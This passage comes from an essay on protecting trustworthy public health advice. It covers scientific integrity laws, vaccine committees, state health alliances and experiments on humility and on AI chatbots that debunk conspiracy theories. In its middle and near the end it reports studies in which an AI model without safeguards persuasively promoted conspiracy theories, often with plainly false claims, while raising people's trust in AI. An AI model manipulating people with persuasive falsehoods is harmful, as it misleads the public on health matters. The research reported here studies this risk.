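Evidence from other disasters suggests that public distrust on its own has a moderate effect. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that raising trust in government to Denmark's level would have cut COVID-19 infections by about 13%, and that raising trust in other people to Denmark's level would have cut them by 40%, though the second figure is probably too high. Recent changes in trust in science have been much smaller than the gap between Denmark and the rest of the world. The first two rows of the table of failure chances therefore look more realistic than the last,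 except for outbreaks close to the threshold between growing and dying out.

Political control of advice is harder to put in such a table because its effects vary so much from case to case. In most years it may change little, but in South Africa one president's refusal to accept a scientific finding led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Suppose that prevention normally fails 20% of the time, but that in one year in ten a government suppresses its experts' warnings and prevention fails 80% of the time. The average failure rate is then only 26%, but that one year accounts for nearly a third of the decade's risk.

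## What protects or restores trustworthy advice

A country that has lost reliable official advice can sometimes rely on judges, nonprofits or foreign agencies instead. It might do better to protect its own institutions before they fail, or repair them quickly afterwards. If it could do either well enough, the fifth premise would be false.

Trying to increase people's trust in institutions without making the institutions deserve it is dangerous, because people often can't tell when a source is misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it.

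The first experiment used a model without its normal safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theories, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. About a quarter of its claims in favour of the theories were plainly false. Yet people who heard the case for the theories rated the arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against did, and their trust in AI rose more. A health agency under political control could probably win trust in a similar way, by sounding informative and telling people what they already half believe.

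### Protecting the advisers

Protections that exist only as government policy are the easiest to remove. In 2021 Biden ordered agencies to strengthen their rules against political interference with science. Trump ordered them to undo those changes in his Gold Standard order. A law would be harder to reverse, but Congress has never passed the Scientific Integrity Act, a bill first introduced in 2017 that would forbid officials from suppressing or altering scientific findings.

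Fixed terms protect advisers only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissing them. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so Trump was free to fire her. Members of the federal vaccine committee also serve terms of up to four years, but Kennedy could still dismiss them all at once.

Advisers who are hard to remove from their posts may turn out to be biased or incompetent, and an elected government would then struggle to replace them. This is a serious objection to job protection for officials who make decisions. It matters less for people who only give advice, because ministers can still reject it.

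Open appointment makes pre-selection harder. For many British public bodies, a panel first decides which candidates are qualified, and a minister who wants someone else must justify the choice publicly. Publishing the advice also makes it easier to see when ministers depart from it. In September 2021 Britain's vaccine committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds, because it thought the health benefit was too small. Ministers then asked the chief medical officers to consider wider effects such as missed schooling, and the officers recommended one dose. Both opinions were public, so parents could see that the disagreement was about more than the medical evidence.

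Expert panels should also publish minority views, especially on rare disasters. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman added his own appendix to the official inquiry's report. He wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. When dissent is published, a politician can quote one dissenter and ignore the rest of the panel. Publishing the vote and each side's reasons would limit the damage.

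These cases show how safeguards can work or fail, but not how much interference they prevent overall. The safeguards also depend on courts and a government willing to obey their rulings.

### Vaccine advice from states and universities

When a government controls its advisers, outside groups can try to duplicate their work. In April 2025 the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre launched the Vaccine Integrity Project, with money from a foundation started by the Walmart heir Christy Walton. Its researchers reviewed more than 500 studies of vaccines against COVID-19, flu and RSV, a common respiratory virus.

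On 3 September California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance, which would issue joint vaccine advice, and Hawaii joined the next day. Several north-eastern states formed a similar group that month. By early 2026, roughly half the states had said they would not follow the reduced federal childhood vaccine schedule.

Some states also made the new advice easier to follow. Massachusetts required insurers to cover the vaccines its own health department recommended, and New York let pharmacists give COVID-19 vaccines without a prescription for each patient. But under federal law, state insurance rules don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and these employers' plans cover roughly two-thirds of workers with job-based insurance. The states also can't replace the federal programme that buys vaccines for about half of American children.

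The new bodies also depend on data that others collect. They can read published studies, but the CDC runs the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which searches the medical records of millions of patients for side effects. If the CDC stopped looking for a rare side effect, a state committee might never learn about it.

The federal health department objected that Democratic-run states had destroyed trust in public health through school closures and mask rules for toddlers. There is some truth in this, since American confidence in scientists fell during the first two years of the pandemic. That history may help explain why many Republicans would ignore the states' vaccine advice, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

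Democrats run nearly all the states in these groups. On the day the western states announced their alliance, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all of the state's vaccine mandates. The official advice parents received therefore came to depend more on which party ran their state, which could widen the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans.

However, the states, the university project and the medical societies mostly agreed with each other, so parents heard two main versions of the advice. There were two because the federal government had changed its own. Annenberg found that far more people would follow the American Academy of Pediatrics than the CDC, which suggests that federal advice alone would not have united the public either.

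The new bodies preserved reliable advice for people who live in participating states or already trust doctors' organisations, but they probably divided the public somewhat further. It is too early to say how many extra vaccinations they led to. Duplicating expert advice would be harder for AI, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps private.

### Uncertainty, humility and resemblance

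Many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will make people less likely to listen to them. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while saying vaguely that the number was uncertain reduced trust more.

Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, tested intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own beliefs may be wrong. In one of their five studies, 317 people read about an invented scientist developing treatments for long COVID. One group read a colleague's description of her as unafraid to admit what she didn't know, another read that she was unafraid to assert what she knew, and a third read a neutral article.

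In this study, scientists had more to gain from avoiding arrogance than from sounding especially humble. On a seven-point scale, people rated the humble scientist's trustworthiness at 6.43, the neutral one's at 6.17 and the arrogant one's at 5.62. The difference between the humble and neutral versions could have been due to chance. Compared with the neutral article, arrogance reduced belief in her research, but humility didn't increase it.

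The last study tested more realistic ways of showing humility, using interviews read by 679 people. When the scientist described the limits of her results, belief in the research fell by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. When she described the limits of her methods, it fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Belief did not fall when she admitted that she had changed her mind or when she shared credit with others, but trust did not clearly increase either.

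People who learn that a study has weaknesses should usually be less sure of its findings, so a drop in belief isn't necessarily a failure. An agency that hides weaknesses to prevent this drop is making itself less trustworthy to keep people's trust. In an outbreak, an agency could instead give its best estimate with a range and say what evidence would change its advice.

Trust in advice can also depend on who gives it. *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* (Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2025) examines groups that have trusted scientists less than others have for 50 years, including women, Black people, rural residents, religious people and those with less education or money. Members of these groups trusted scientists who shared their characteristics more, and generally saw them as kinder and more honest. People from more trusting groups were mostly indifferent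 to whether scientists resembled them, so a wider range of scientists should gain some trust among the less trusting groups without losing much among the others.

The potential gain is limited by who becomes a scientist. The University of Rochester's *When people see themselves in science, they trust it more* reports that 92% of American scientists come from non-rural areas. An agency can quickly choose a rural doctor to explain a vaccine, but changing the makeup of the profession takes much longer. Resemblance to the audience also does not make advice correct, and a dishonest agency could choose its spokespeople the same way.

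### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI itself might help correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those reasons with evidence, while others discussed an unrelated topic. The discussions of the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, so a person who had been 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. The effect lasted at least two months.

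In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, to the paper. The researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* adds that a coding error had put extra rows in the public dataset. The researchers' corrected data, released that September, reduced the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 people but left the 20% estimate unchanged. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The errors therefore suggest that the paper was poorly checked, but they do little to undermine its main finding.

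The same three researchers later tested why the conversations work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, with GPT-4** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
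| Much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, with GPT-5.2** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the first experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds. The researchers suggest that humans might do equally well with the same evidence at hand, which would be encouraging for doctors who answer patients' questions about vaccines.

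Conspiracy theories are harder to debunk during an emergency because less evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested chatbot conversations soon after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants discussed their theory with the chatbot, read a list of 15 facts or talked about cats and dogs. The conversations about the theory lowered belief by about seven points more than the chat about pets, and the fact list by only about one. An agency that publishes a list of facts about a new virus may therefore change few minds unless somebody also answers people's particular doubts.

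Seven points is a modest change, and even the larger effects leave most of those who believed the theory still believing it. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the needs that drew people to the theories remain. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, which people who deeply distrust official sources might refuse.

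AI conversations can spread reliable advice, but they can't replace the institution that makes it reliable, because whoever controls the chatbot decides what it argues for. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, promoting a theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and debunking still worked nearly as well as before. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. These results are encouraging, but a health minister who rejects the evidence on vaccines could still commission a system without such restrictions.

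### How strong is the evidence?

In 2026 Wellcome published three reports it had commissioned from the research institute RAND Europe. One of them, *Public Trust in Science* (Coringrato, Besse and colleagues, 2026), reviews research from Europe, the United States and Canada. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* summarises the gaps in the research. Many surveys combine trust in scientists, institutions and science as a whole, and few studies are experiments or follow changes over time. Researchers seldom study active distrust, the belief that scientists mislead people, separately from lack of interest.

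The experiments described here fill some of these gaps, but they mostly measure what people say within minutes or days. They cannot show whether a humble scientist or a patient chatbot would persuade someone to obey a long quarantine. Asher and Jesper-Mir say in *What can we learn from the research on public trust in science?* that many research projects now include public engagement, but that more research is needed on how it affects trust.

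The review gives five qualities that make science trustworthy: expertise, integrity, benevolence, transparency and responsiveness. Scientists tend to emphasise expertise, while the public also asks about motives and funding. But Wellcome's *Public Trust in Science and Scientific Trustworthiness* (2026) warns that openness about uncertainty makes some people more trusting and deepens the doubts of others, especially those already sceptical. Scientists therefore can't win everyone's trust with a single way of speaking.

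RAND also found little research on hard-to-fake signals of trustworthiness. Such signals could serve both aims at once. An AI institute that has published a test result embarrassing to its own minister gives people a much better reason to believe it is independent than one that only says it is. Oliver and Pearce, in a report for the British Academy, similarly found that using science does not in itself increase trust in a policy. People trust institutions and leaders they see as competent, honest and fair.

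### What could work in time

New AI models arrive every few months, so a safeguard that takes a decade may come too late for the most dangerous ones. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing votes, reasons and dissent | Weeks | Ministers can still ignore the advice |
| Choosing more persuasive spokespeople | Weeks | Does not improve the advice |
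| Evidence reviews by states or universities | Months | Depend on data that others collect |
| AI conversations about false claims | Months | Reach only people willing to talk |
| Laws on integrity, appointments and fixed terms | One to several years | Need a majority, and courts to enforce them |
| A more representative scientific workforce | A decade or more | Depends on schools and universities |

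Other slow measures include rebuilding local news, as Demos recommends, and improving the health services that seem to shape people's trust in science. Nobody knows how long lost trust takes to return. Confidence in the American health agencies barely changed between February and August 2026, even though a court restored the older childhood vaccine schedule in March.

The fifth premise therefore probably holds for the next few years. Like the substitutes described earlier, the quick measures do more to preserve and spread existing knowledge than to gather new knowledge or make a government act. The premise is less likely to hold over a longer period, because good laws could prevent some of the loss.

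Those laws would have to survive changes of government. The political scientist James Druckman, quoted in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, fears that American support for science could end up "ping-ponging", with each administration undoing what the last one did. A law has a better chance of lasting if it addresses complaints from both parties. Congress could, for example, keep the Gold Standard order's rules on open data, uncertainty and dissent, have career scientists rather than political appointees enforce them, and apply the same law to the government's AI testers.
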